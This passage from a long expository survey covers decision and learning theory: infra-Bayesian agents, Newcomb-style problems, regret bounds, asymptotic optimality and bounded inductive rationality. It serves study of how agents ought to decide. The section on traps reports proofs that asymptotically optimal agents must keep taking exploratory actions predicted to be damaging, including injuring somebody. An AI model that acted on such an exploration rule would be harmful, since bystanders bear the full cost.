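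The rule becomes ordinary expected value if the interval shrinks to a single probability, and plain maximin if it grows to cover everything from 0 to 1. Statisticians use a similar compromise called *Γ-minimax*, choosing the rule whose largest Bayes risk over a set Γ of priors is as small as possible. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the version for payoffs, *maxmin expected utility*, from axioms about preferences. Under one of these axioms, an agent indifferent between two gambles never considers a mixture of them worse, which fits the coin toss between colours. Wyeth and Hutter use the same rule when they interpret AIXI's missing probability as ignorance.

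Gelb's essay shows how the rule can protect an agent from an opponent it can't model. Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with a probability of 1/2 that the answer is yes. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with his answers. He values the bet at 5 cents and accepts. But Omega knows the true answers, predicts Bob's, and asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob wins only if he would be right about both, so he averages

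0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

Ingrid uses a credal set that leaves open how Omega picks the question. For every way of betting, the set contains a distribution under which she loses on average, so she refuses. A Bayesian who thought a hostile Omega likely enough would refuse too, but Ingrid doesn't need to know how likely it is.

### A prior over partial hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis H gives a credal set H(π) for each policy π. With a weight wᵢ for each hypothesis Hᵢ, the score of a policy is

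Σ wᵢ × (the lowest expected payoff of π over Hᵢ(π)).

A hypothesis might be that every second bit in a sequence comes from a coin with a certain bias, with no assumption about the other bits. The series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a similar simplification for agents that move between states. The agent can group many states and leave open what happens inside each group, while still having a guarantee about the full environment.

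One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work was suspicious of choosing policies by the worst case, arguing that the possibility of dying from a stroke within seconds is no basis for planning. Kosoy replied that some hypotheses put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent can learn such a hypothesis and plan accordingly. The agent therefore assumes the worst only about things it cannot learn.

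A hypothesis also has little effect on the agent's choice if its worst case is equally bad whatever the agent does. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.95 guarantees a payoff of 0.7 for one act and 0.3 for another. A second hypothesis, with weight 0.05, allows anything to happen, including a meteor strike that makes every payoff 0. The acts score 0.665 and 0.285, and the second hypothesis adds nothing to either score. Under plain maximin, both acts would score 0 because of the meteor. The same would happen here if the agent had a single hypothesis whose credal set included everything the two hypotheses allow. A designer therefore has to decide which uncertainties belong in the prior and which in the credal sets.

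### Newcomb's problem, step by step

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* represents Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor as a game against nature, which chooses the prediction to maximize the agent's loss. The loss is 0 if the agent gets $1,000,000 and 1 if it gets $1,000.

A perfect predictor can't be wrong, so the model treats any act that conflicts with the prediction as a contradiction and deletes that outcome's probability without redistributing it. The remaining probabilities can then add up to less than 1, which ordinary credal sets don't allow. A deleted outcome adds no loss, so a wrong prediction can't raise the worst-case loss.

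| Agent's policy | Loss if nature predicts one-boxing | Loss if nature predicts two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Two-box | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

The agent one-boxes. In Counterfactual Mugging, let the loss be 0 for gaining $10,000, 1 for losing $100 and 0.990 for no change. If the agent would pay, a correct prediction gives an average loss of 0.5. A wrong prediction removes the heads branch and leaves a loss of 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 from tails. The worst case is therefore 0.5 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so the agent pays, as a UDT agent would.

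The agent also does well in XOR Blackmail, where EDT fails. A house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. An EDT agent that gets the letter pays because paying is evidence that there are no termites. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, so its average loss is $10,000, compared with $10,990 for the EDT agent.

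### A prediction the agent can never refute

The method fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box when the agent sees it is full. The best policy is to take only box B when it is full, which earns $1,000,000.

In the model, nature can predict that the agent would take both boxes on seeing box B full, and therefore leave box B empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction. The model therefore includes an outcome that can't happen to an agent with the best policy. The infra-Bayesian agent expects an empty box whatever it does, so it settles for $1,000 and is indifferent about what it would do if the box were full.

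The problem lacks a property called *pseudocausality*. A problem has this property if there is a best policy π* such that any policy that matches π* in every situation it actually meets is also a best policy. Here, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing a full box only ever sees an empty one. It can do exactly what π* prescribes for an empty box and still earn much less than an agent that follows π*. For problems with the property, the lowest loss in the model approaches the true lowest loss when the agent faces the problem repeatedly and gives enough weight to later rounds.

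Noise can restore the property. Suppose Omega fills the box with probability ε even when it predicts that the agent would take both. If nature keeps wrongly predicting this about an agent that would one-box, each round has a probability ε of showing the agent a full box and letting it contradict the prediction. After n rounds, only (1−ε)ⁿ of the probability remains. With ε = 0.01, that is 37 percent after 100 rounds and 0.004 percent after 1,000. The wrong prediction eventually stops being the worst case, so one-boxing on seeing a full box becomes optimal.

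Repetition doesn't help with diagonal problems, because Skalse's construction also works against the infra-Bayesian theory. Pseudocausality ensures that the agent finds the best policy given how the problem responds to the agent's theory, but the problem may give agents with other theories better options.

### How fast can such an agent learn?

In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among acts called "arms", after slot machines, and sees what each choice produces. Kosoy studies bandits in which each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. In every round, nature picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and may base its choice on everything that has happened so far. Regret over N rounds is

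N × (the best guaranteed payoff per round) − (the agent's expected total payoff),

where the guarantee is the one available to somebody who knows the true credal sets. This is an easier target than the best payoff any procedure could get.

One example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of their trips is constant, but the split between destinations changes with the weather, the films and the lights. An ordinary bandit algorithm that assumes fixed probabilities can't handle this. If the credal sets depend on the unknown parameters in a suitably linear way, as they do here, Kosoy's algorithm has a regret of about √N after N days, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the average regret per day falls roughly tenfold when the number of days grows a hundredfold.

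Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to general classes of partial hypotheses. For linear bandits, they reduce the dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis class from Z² to Z. They also cover tasks that an agent repeats in episodes of H steps, with S states and A acts. Over T episodes, the regret is at most about

H × √(S³AT).

An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is better when T is large. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the guaranteed payoff, partly because regret against the best act in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Neither bound requires a prior, since both hold for every hypothesis in the class.

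### The first implemented agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) implements the theory in working programs. At each step, the agent computes the lowest expected payoff of every policy on a finite list, follows the policy whose lowest expected payoff is highest, and updates its beliefs. It stores only the corners of each set of beliefs, because the lowest expected payoff always occurs at a corner.

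The update needs care, since simply taking the worst case again after each observation can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a light turns red or green. Red pays 1 whatever the agent does, and after green it must choose a bold or a cautious act. Its set of beliefs has two corners:

| | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of green | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Payoff of the bold act | 0.9 | 0 |
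| Payoff of the cautious act | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Before the light changes, planning to be bold is worth 0.95 under A and 0.99 under B, while planning to be cautious is worth 0.70 under A and 0.994 under B. The bold plan has the better worst case, so the agent prefers it. But if the light turns green and the agent conditions both distributions on this, the bold act has a worst case of 0 and the cautious act has a worst case of 0.4, so the agent switches to the cautious act.

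The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping two numbers with each distribution: the probability the distribution gave to the observation, and the payoff expected from the branches that didn't happen. For A, both are 0.5, so the bold act is still worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. For B, it is still worth 0.99, so the agent keeps to its plan.

In ordinary two-armed bandits, an infra-Bayesian agent with one distribution behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. In a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 and $10 in place of the usual amounts, the agent acted optimally, one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent and two-boxing when it was lower. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

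Another test had two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret, measured against the better arm, is at most 0.3 per step. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better can have a regret of 0.5 per step. This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents, because one with a uniform prior over the possible chances would also pull the second arm.

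The final test is more informative. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-looking arm occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated safe and risky worlds as possibilities with no probabilities attached, and the Bayesian agents had a prior:

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
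|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disastrous results of a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with the right prior. The programs handle only small sets of hypotheses and stateless problems with finitely many outcomes, so an act can't change the situation the agent faces next. The agents' worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, N, rather than to √N as in the theoretical results.

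### Is the agent too cautious?

One critic imagined an agent that understands most of physics but not one kind of particle. If a lab ran data about the particle through an insecure computer, the agent might assume the computer now contained a hostile superintelligence and blow up the lab. Kosoy answered that the agent has a prior over hypotheses and doesn't start out completely ignorant.

Appel and Kosoy support this using their definition of regret. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since each describes only part of the world. An agent with low regret on all of them must earn roughly the best payoff that any true hypothesis guarantees, so it takes advantage of an environment that isn't hostile.

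This reply works only if the class includes a specific enough hypothesis. In the test with changing chances, the agent would never have switched to the first arm, even if that arm had paid out 70 percent of the time for years, because its only hypothesis allowed the arm to get worse at any moment. If the class had also included the hypothesis that the first arm always pays out at least 65 percent of the time, a low-regret agent would have had to earn about that much.

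So the choice of sets matters as much as a Bayesian's choice of prior. An agent that puts the probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6 will pay up to $40 for Ellsberg's bet, while one that puts it between 0.3 and 0.7 will pay only up to $30. When another reader asked what facts about the world determine the right set, Kosoy answered that an ordinary credal set is a claim that the true distribution lies inside it. That claim is either true or false, but many sets of different widths can contain the true distribution. A designer can include hypotheses of several widths and let the agent learn which ones hold, though a larger class of hypotheses generally takes longer to learn.

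The regret bounds don't rely on a prior because they cover problems that start afresh in each round or episode, so one bad act can't ruin everything afterwards. A dogmatic prior like Leike and Hutter's can still trap an infra-Bayesian agent. Kosoy regards permanent traps as largely a separate problem from the one the theory addresses.

### The cost of computation

A learner with low regret is of little use if no computer can run it, and Appel and Kosoy's bounds cover regret but not running time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a fast learner for one special case, in which the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball, the payoff is linear, and the unknown credal sets come from linear constraints on the average outcome.

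The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the average outcomes it has found to be possible. It picks the arm that looks best according to a deliberately optimistic score, and plays it until the results depart too far from the ellipsoid. It then enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. The number of these updates grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. An earlier version, which played each arm for a fixed number of rounds, had a regret of about T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

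Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of results) or if the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat sides). In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

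Learning is easy again if there are only a few arms, because Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, runs quickly and has regret of about √T. But if each arm is a complete policy for a task with many steps, there are usually far too many arms to list.

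## Long-run learning: do as well as possible in the end

Many agents spend their whole life in one environment, without the fresh starts that the infra-Bayesian regret bounds rely on. An agent that doesn't know its environment will make mistakes at first, whatever procedure it uses. We could overlook these mistakes and require only that its performance eventually approaches the best attainable, whichever environment it is in. Learning theorists call this *asymptotic optimality*. Its definition needs no prior, and unlike admissibility, it rules out an agent that presses the left button forever.

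### Strong and weak optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions. Let V(t) be the average of the agent's rewards from step t onwards, with later rewards weighted less, and let V\*(t) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history. A policy is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if the gap V\*(t) − V(t) tends to zero in every environment in the class. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average gap over the first n steps,

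(1/n) × Σ [V\*(t) − V(t)],

tends to zero as n grows.

For example, suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0. An agent that plays the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in its first million steps, so it is weakly optimal. But if each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, the gap is at least 0.1 at every mistake. The mistakes never end, so the agent isn't strongly optimal.

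Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Suppose, with the same discounting, that pressing "up" always pays 0.5 and pressing "down" always pays 0. Pressing "down" three times in a row reduces the agent's value from 0.5 to at most 0.36, so a strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often. Suppose it never does so after step 1,000. A second environment is the same until step 1,000, but after that "down" pays 1 from the third consecutive press onwards. The agent never discovers this, so it gets the same rewards in both environments and its value stays at or below 0.5, although holding "down" would be worth 0.81.

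The proof relies on a step after which the agent never tries three presses again, but an agent that randomises may have no such step. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use this to build an agent called Inq that is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length, and the more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next step. The probability of exploring falls to zero, but slowly enough that Inq never stops exploring for good. The result requires that the agent doesn't look further and further ahead over time.

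### Computation and foresight

A diagonal argument shows that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. For any such policy, we can construct an environment that runs the agent's program at each step and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program selects. The agent always gets 0, although an agent that knew the environment would always get 1.

Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable agent could meet the standard by randomising, but a small change to their environment shows that it can't. With two acts available, the environment can estimate the agent's probabilities and give a reward of 1 only for an act that the agent takes with probability below 2/3. The agent then averages less than 2/3 per step, while the best policy still averages 1. Any agent that meets the standard for all computable environments is therefore uncomputable and can't be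 implemented.

The weak version can also be impossible to achieve if the agent becomes more far-sighted with age. Suppose the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). At step t, half the remaining weight falls on the next t steps, so the agent always looks about as many steps ahead as it has already taken. An environment can make a higher reward available only after an experiment that lasts from step t to step 2t. An agent that keeps running such experiments wastes a fixed share of its time, but one that stops may miss the higher reward. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under this weighting.

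Under geometric discounting, where each reward counts a fixed fraction less than the one before, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. The policy acts as if it were in the first environment on a list that fits its observations. At each step k, it also has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log k steps, which adds up to roughly a hundred random actions in the first million steps.

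### Why AIXI stops exploring too soon

AIXI, the Bayesian agent with the universal prior, is not even weakly optimal. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it eventually stops exploring in some environments. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability 1/2 to it giving 0 forever. The agent considers an early switch to 1 more likely than a late one, and assigns probability 1/4 to the button giving 1 from the beginning.

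With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain button once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 percent sure that the button will never pay. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never presses it again. If the button starts paying at step 1,000, the agent misses half the available reward from then on.

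The agent has made no mistake by its own beliefs. A long-run standard demands more exploration than those beliefs justify, and researchers have found several ways to supply it:

| Agent | How it explores | What researchers have proved for computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Only when it expects exploration to pay | Not weakly optimal |
| Thompson sampling | Draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, then draws again | The expected gap tends to zero |
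| BayesExp | Explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold, which falls over time | Weakly optimal, if its horizon grows more slowly than its age |
| Inq | Explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn | Strongly optimal, if its horizon is bounded |

In the example with two buttons, a Thompson sampling agent sometimes draws an environment in which the uncertain button has started to give a prize. After a failure at step 100, the chance of drawing one rises towards about 1 in 100 and stays there until the agent tries again. So the agent will try again, and it will find the prize if there is one. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap tends to zero in any countable class of environments. They also show that the agent isn't strongly optimal, because it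 follows each sampled plan for a fixed time even when abandoning it would be better.

When BayesExp explores, it acts to change its beliefs as much as possible. If its prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so exploration becomes rare. Leike and Hutter point out that it approaches optimal performance on average whichever universal machine defines its prior. This is an advantage over AIXI, which a dogmatic prior can trap forever.

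Learning to do well in the long run can require large short-run losses. Leike and colleagues describe a problem in which one arm is known to give a reward slightly below 1, and exactly one of n other arms gives 1 while the rest give 0. With a hundred other arms and a safe reward of 0.99, a Bayesian agent takes the safe arm and loses 1 over a hundred pulls, compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about fifty arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. It can still be asymptotically optimal because this loss is finite.

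A smaller class of environments allows a stronger guarantee. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, consider an agent that knows it is in one of finitely many deterministic environments. It acts as if it is in the most favourable one that its observations haven't ruled out. If the observations never contradict this assumption, the agent gets the reward it predicted, which is at least as high as the best it could get in the true environment. Otherwise it rules out an environment, which can happen only finitely often. With ten environments and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent falls short of the optimal value by more than 1 percent of the maximum value on at most 460 steps.

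### Traps

V\*(t) is the best value achievable *from the agent's current situation*. Suppose a robot drives off a cliff on its first day and can never earn reward again. The best policy for the wrecked robot also earns nothing, so the gap is zero and the robot counts as asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and consider it unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with inescapable states.

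The standard also requires the agent to take such risks. Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly optimal agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it stops trying some course of action after n attempts. Some computable environment looks the same up to that point but gives the maximum reward forever after attempt n + 1. The agent must do well there too, so it can't stop at n attempts. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment gives almost the maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found one would have no reason to keep looking.

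If a course of action has a 5 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving a hundred attempts is 0.6 percent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has recurring opportunities to destroy itself. The weak version of asymptotic optimality leads to a similar result. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to try.

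Being "incapacitated" is not always as bad as it sounds. A guard rail incapacitates a robot in this sense when it removes the robot's opportunities to drive off a cliff. But the theorem applies to any event, not just the agent's destruction. If the event is "the robot injures somebody", then the robot either injures somebody or loses the ability to do so, and expecting the injury won't stop it. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it predicts that they are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

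None of this affects a theorem about limits, because a finite number of disasters doesn't change the limit, and a permanent disaster lowers the benchmark to the best the agent can still achieve. But the people around a deployed system suffer the full harm. They compare a wrecked robot with one that stayed on the road, not with the best a wrecked robot can do. They also use the system for a limited time, and results for such general classes usually don't establish how soon the agent will perform well.

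Many theorists avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. Leike and colleagues require that if an agent follows the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best one, it does almost as well from then on as an agent that followed the best policy all along. With this assumption and suitable discounting, Thompson sampling's average regret per step tends to zero. The assumption is reasonable in a simulator that a developer can reset after a crash, but not on a public road. Cohen and colleagues argue that an algorithm may fail catastrophically if it wrongly assumes every mistake is reversible, whereas it usually does only slightly worse if it wrongly assumes that noise follows a bell curve.

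A more modest standard is to do at least as well as a mentor, such as a human pilot, in the limit. An agent called Mentee meets this standard. It explores by letting the mentor choose its acts, and it hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit it almost never needs help. The theorem doesn't guarantee that Mentee explores safely. That depends on choosing a mentor we can trust not to cause a disaster, though the mentor doesn't have to be an expert.

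Another option is to take a different limit. In the comments on Finnveden's post *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy argues that if an agent cares mostly about the next thousand years, how well it does in a million years matters little. Kosoy therefore measures performance from the start and asks what happens as the agent becomes more patient. Falling into a trap early then counts as a large loss, but no agent can guarantee a small loss in every environment with traps.

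### When payoffs depend on the policy

So far, the environment has responded only to the agent's acts. In what Bell and colleagues call *Newcomblike decision processes*, payoffs also depend on the agent's policy. As the two-boxing learner showed, an agent that learns the value of each act can settle on a policy only if each of the policy's acts is best given that the agent follows it. Bell and colleagues call such a policy *ratifiable*, after Jeffrey's ratificationism.

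If rewards vary continuously with the policy, there is always a ratifiable policy, but it needn't be a good one. Suppose an agent plays a game against an opponent that uses the same policy. Both get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because an agent that chose A against an opponent who chooses B would get 0 instead of 1. A learner may therefore settle on B and get 1 when it could get 2.

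In Death in Damascus, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability 1/2. But ε-greedy learners, a common kind, can't converge to this policy. An ε-greedy learner nearly always takes the act that currently looks best and occasionally explores, so it never gives both cities equal probability. Even if the learner spends half its days in each city over the long run, Death can predict where it will probably be on any given day, so the learner's average reward is close to 0 instead of 5.

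A softmax learner gives higher probability to acts with higher estimated values, and its probabilities change more gradually. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 even if Death is there. The best policy is to flee with probability 2/3, and the learner reliably found it if its exploration decreased slowly enough.

Softmax learners can also fail to converge. In the Repellor Problem, which has three acts, the only ratifiable policy gives each act probability 1/3. Bell and colleagues designed the rewards so that a learner close to this policy tends to move away from it, and prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

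Bell and colleagues also studied rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays with the same probabilities as the agent, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that always plays rock always draws, so it averages 0, while mixing evenly averages −3. But once the agent mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, and paper begins to look better. In experiments, ε-greedy learners kept switching between the three moves, staying with each for longer as time passed. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the switching never ends.

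A learner that assigns values to whole policies can avoid some of these failures. Bell and colleagues cite results in which such learners can find the best policy among those they consider. The learner must try each policy long enough to see how the environment responds, so in an environment with traps it can still get permanently stuck while exploring.

### Agents that can't work out what their options are worth

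*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for agents with limited computing power. Suppose an agent can take either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is almost certainly infeasible. If it can't predict the digit better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

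Unlimited knowledge would also cause trouble. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, another diagonal problem, one option gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew the value of both options would know which one it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider agents that face a long series of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a set of hypotheses, such as all those it can compute within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* satisfies two conditions:

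- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward in these tests falls further and further below what the hypothesis promised.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between taking a known amount x and betting on a new, unpredictable digit of π. One hypothesis recommends taking x and promises a reward of x. Taking x always yields that reward, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49. Betting yields more than that on average, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49, and similar hypotheses that promise values closer to 0.5 raise this minimum to 0.5. The agent then has to *earn*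 at least the larger of x and 0.5 on average. It can do this only by nearly always betting on the digit when x is below 0.5 and taking x when x is higher.

In a series of Adversarial Offers, the hypothesis "take the first option and expect 1/2" is always accurate. The hypothesis "take the second option and expect 1" fails every time, because the second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. The agent therefore learns to take the first option and earns 1/2. Some other agent could earn 1 by taking the second option, as is usual in a diagonal problem. That doesn't count against this agent, because the standard compares it only with advice that would work *if it followed that advice*.

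A computer program can meet this standard, unlike strong and weak optimality over all computable environments. The standard also gives useful guarantees. For example, if one option guarantees a certain reward, the agent eventually earns at least that much on average. But the standard allows any behaviour at first, and when two agents that meet it play each other, they can settle on any outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, this includes both mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal.

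The approach of Oesterheld and colleagues doesn't solve the problem of traps either, because they judge each choice only by its immediate reward. A hypothesis that keeps recommending a dangerous act and promising the maximum reward would have to fail repeatedly before the agent could reject it for good.

### Does a decision theory make sense without a learner?

Decision theorists usually give an agent a model of its situation, such as a causal graph, and ask which act it should choose. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy takes a more radical position and argues that these steps can't be separated, because a type of model is meaningful only together with a method for learning models of that type. Someone who says that an agent believes Omega is a reliable predictor should also explain how the agent came to believe it.

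If Newcomb's problem is repeated, Kosoy expects any reinforcement learner to end up one-boxing, because one-boxing gets it the money. The learner may look like a CDT agent, but in the model it learns, taking one box causes the money to appear. Bell and colleagues' learners can settle only on two-boxing, because their predictor works differently. If the predictor forecasts each choice, the agent finds a full box whenever it takes only that box, so it learns to one-box. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor responds only to the agent's probabilities, so two-boxing always looks better. They consider this version more realistic for AI, since a program can randomise its choices while its source code reveals the probabilities.

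Kosoy applies the same reasoning to XOR Blackmail. Over many rounds, an agent with partial hypotheses can learn that termites appear 1 percent of the time whatever it does. This guarantees an average loss of at most $10,000 per round if it never pays. The agent's observations also fit the hypothesis that paying prevents termites, but that hypothesis guarantees very little because the agent can pay only when a letter arrives. It therefore has no effect on what the agent eventually does.

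Counterfactual Mugging is harder, because an agent that sees heads never observes what would have happened on tails. Kosoy doubts that an agent could learn this from experience unless it could commit in advance, and isn't convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve the problem.

Abramdemski agreed that decision theory and learning belong together, but objected that an agent may face its last predictor when no later rounds remain to reward one-boxing. A predictor with the agent's source code could still forecast its choice correctly, so a predictable one-boxer would do better. Kosoy accepted that a learner would end up two-boxing against a predictor that only analyses its code and ignores its past choices, but doubted that a problem with such a weak predictor is fair.

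Kosoy's argument is a good reason to ask where an agent's model came from, but an agent can still face a one-off problem. For example, an AI could learn from a document that another company has a copy of the AI's code, without ever having dealt with that company. It would then have to choose a policy before it had any experience of how the company responds.

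## The objection that payoffs are the wrong test of rationality

Dominance, Bayes risk, minimax regret and asymptotic optimality all score a procedure by what its users end up with. Many causal decision theorists admit that two-boxers end up with less money than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, but deny that this makes two-boxing irrational. If they are right, a procedure can do badly by all of these standards and still select the rational option.

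### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Wells (2019) reports in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that by 1981 one-boxers were taunting two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis, a two-boxer, named a short paper after the taunt. He and, later, James Joyce replied that the predictor offers two-boxers less, and most causal theorists still give this reply. Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if box B contains a million dollars, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is empty. Each two-boxer therefore did as well as anyone could have with the same boxes.

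Joyce's version of the problem, which Greene (2018) quotes in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes this reply look strong. A rich psychologist who is good at predicting your choices stops you on the way to the bank and offers you $1,000. Last Friday the psychologist paid $1,000,000 into your account if they predicted you would refuse, and nothing if they predicted you would accept. Refusing the $1,000 now can't change what is already in your account.

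Wells compares Newcomb's problem with a game in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only that box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer but throws away $1,000 a month by leaving the other box. Wells thinks the same is true of one-boxers if the predictor uses a brain scan that detects some property one-boxers tend to have. Levinstein and Soares's blue-eyed agent took both boxes, as Green does, but only because the forecast didn't depend on its decision.

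Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, argues that comparing earnings is relevant only if the agents face the same choice, and that the two sides disagree about what "the same choice" means. Schwarz holds fixed everything outside the agent's control, including the contents of the box, so two-boxers always do better. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, holds fixed the agent's information, so one-boxers do better. Defenders of FDT go further and compare agents who see different amounts in transparent boxes. Schwarz admits that none of these interpretations, including his own, has a justification that the other sides would accept.

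EDT can also lose such comparisons. In an example that Schwarz takes from Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 percent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor announces whether the bet will win. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if the agent has been told it will win and loses less if it has been told it will lose. It loses 70 cents a game on average, while a CDT agent bets on the Yankees and makes 70 cents. Ahmed replies that the loss isn't foreseeable from what the agent knows when it bets. But Schwarz points out that judging rules by their expected payoff conditional on the act, given the agent's information, is just judging them by EDT.

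### Wealth and wealth creation

A causal theorist may still want some connection between being rational and getting rich. Gallow looks for one in *Riches and Rationality*, through a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. When the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, Erica averages $900,000 and Chloe averages $101,000. Chloe first proposes comparing herself with Erica over a series of games in which box B is full equally often for both.

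This has a problem in another game, where $100 is behind whichever of two doors the predictor expects the player not to open. If we give two players with different strategies equal opportunities, by holding fixed how often the money is behind each door, the predictor can't be equally good at predicting both.

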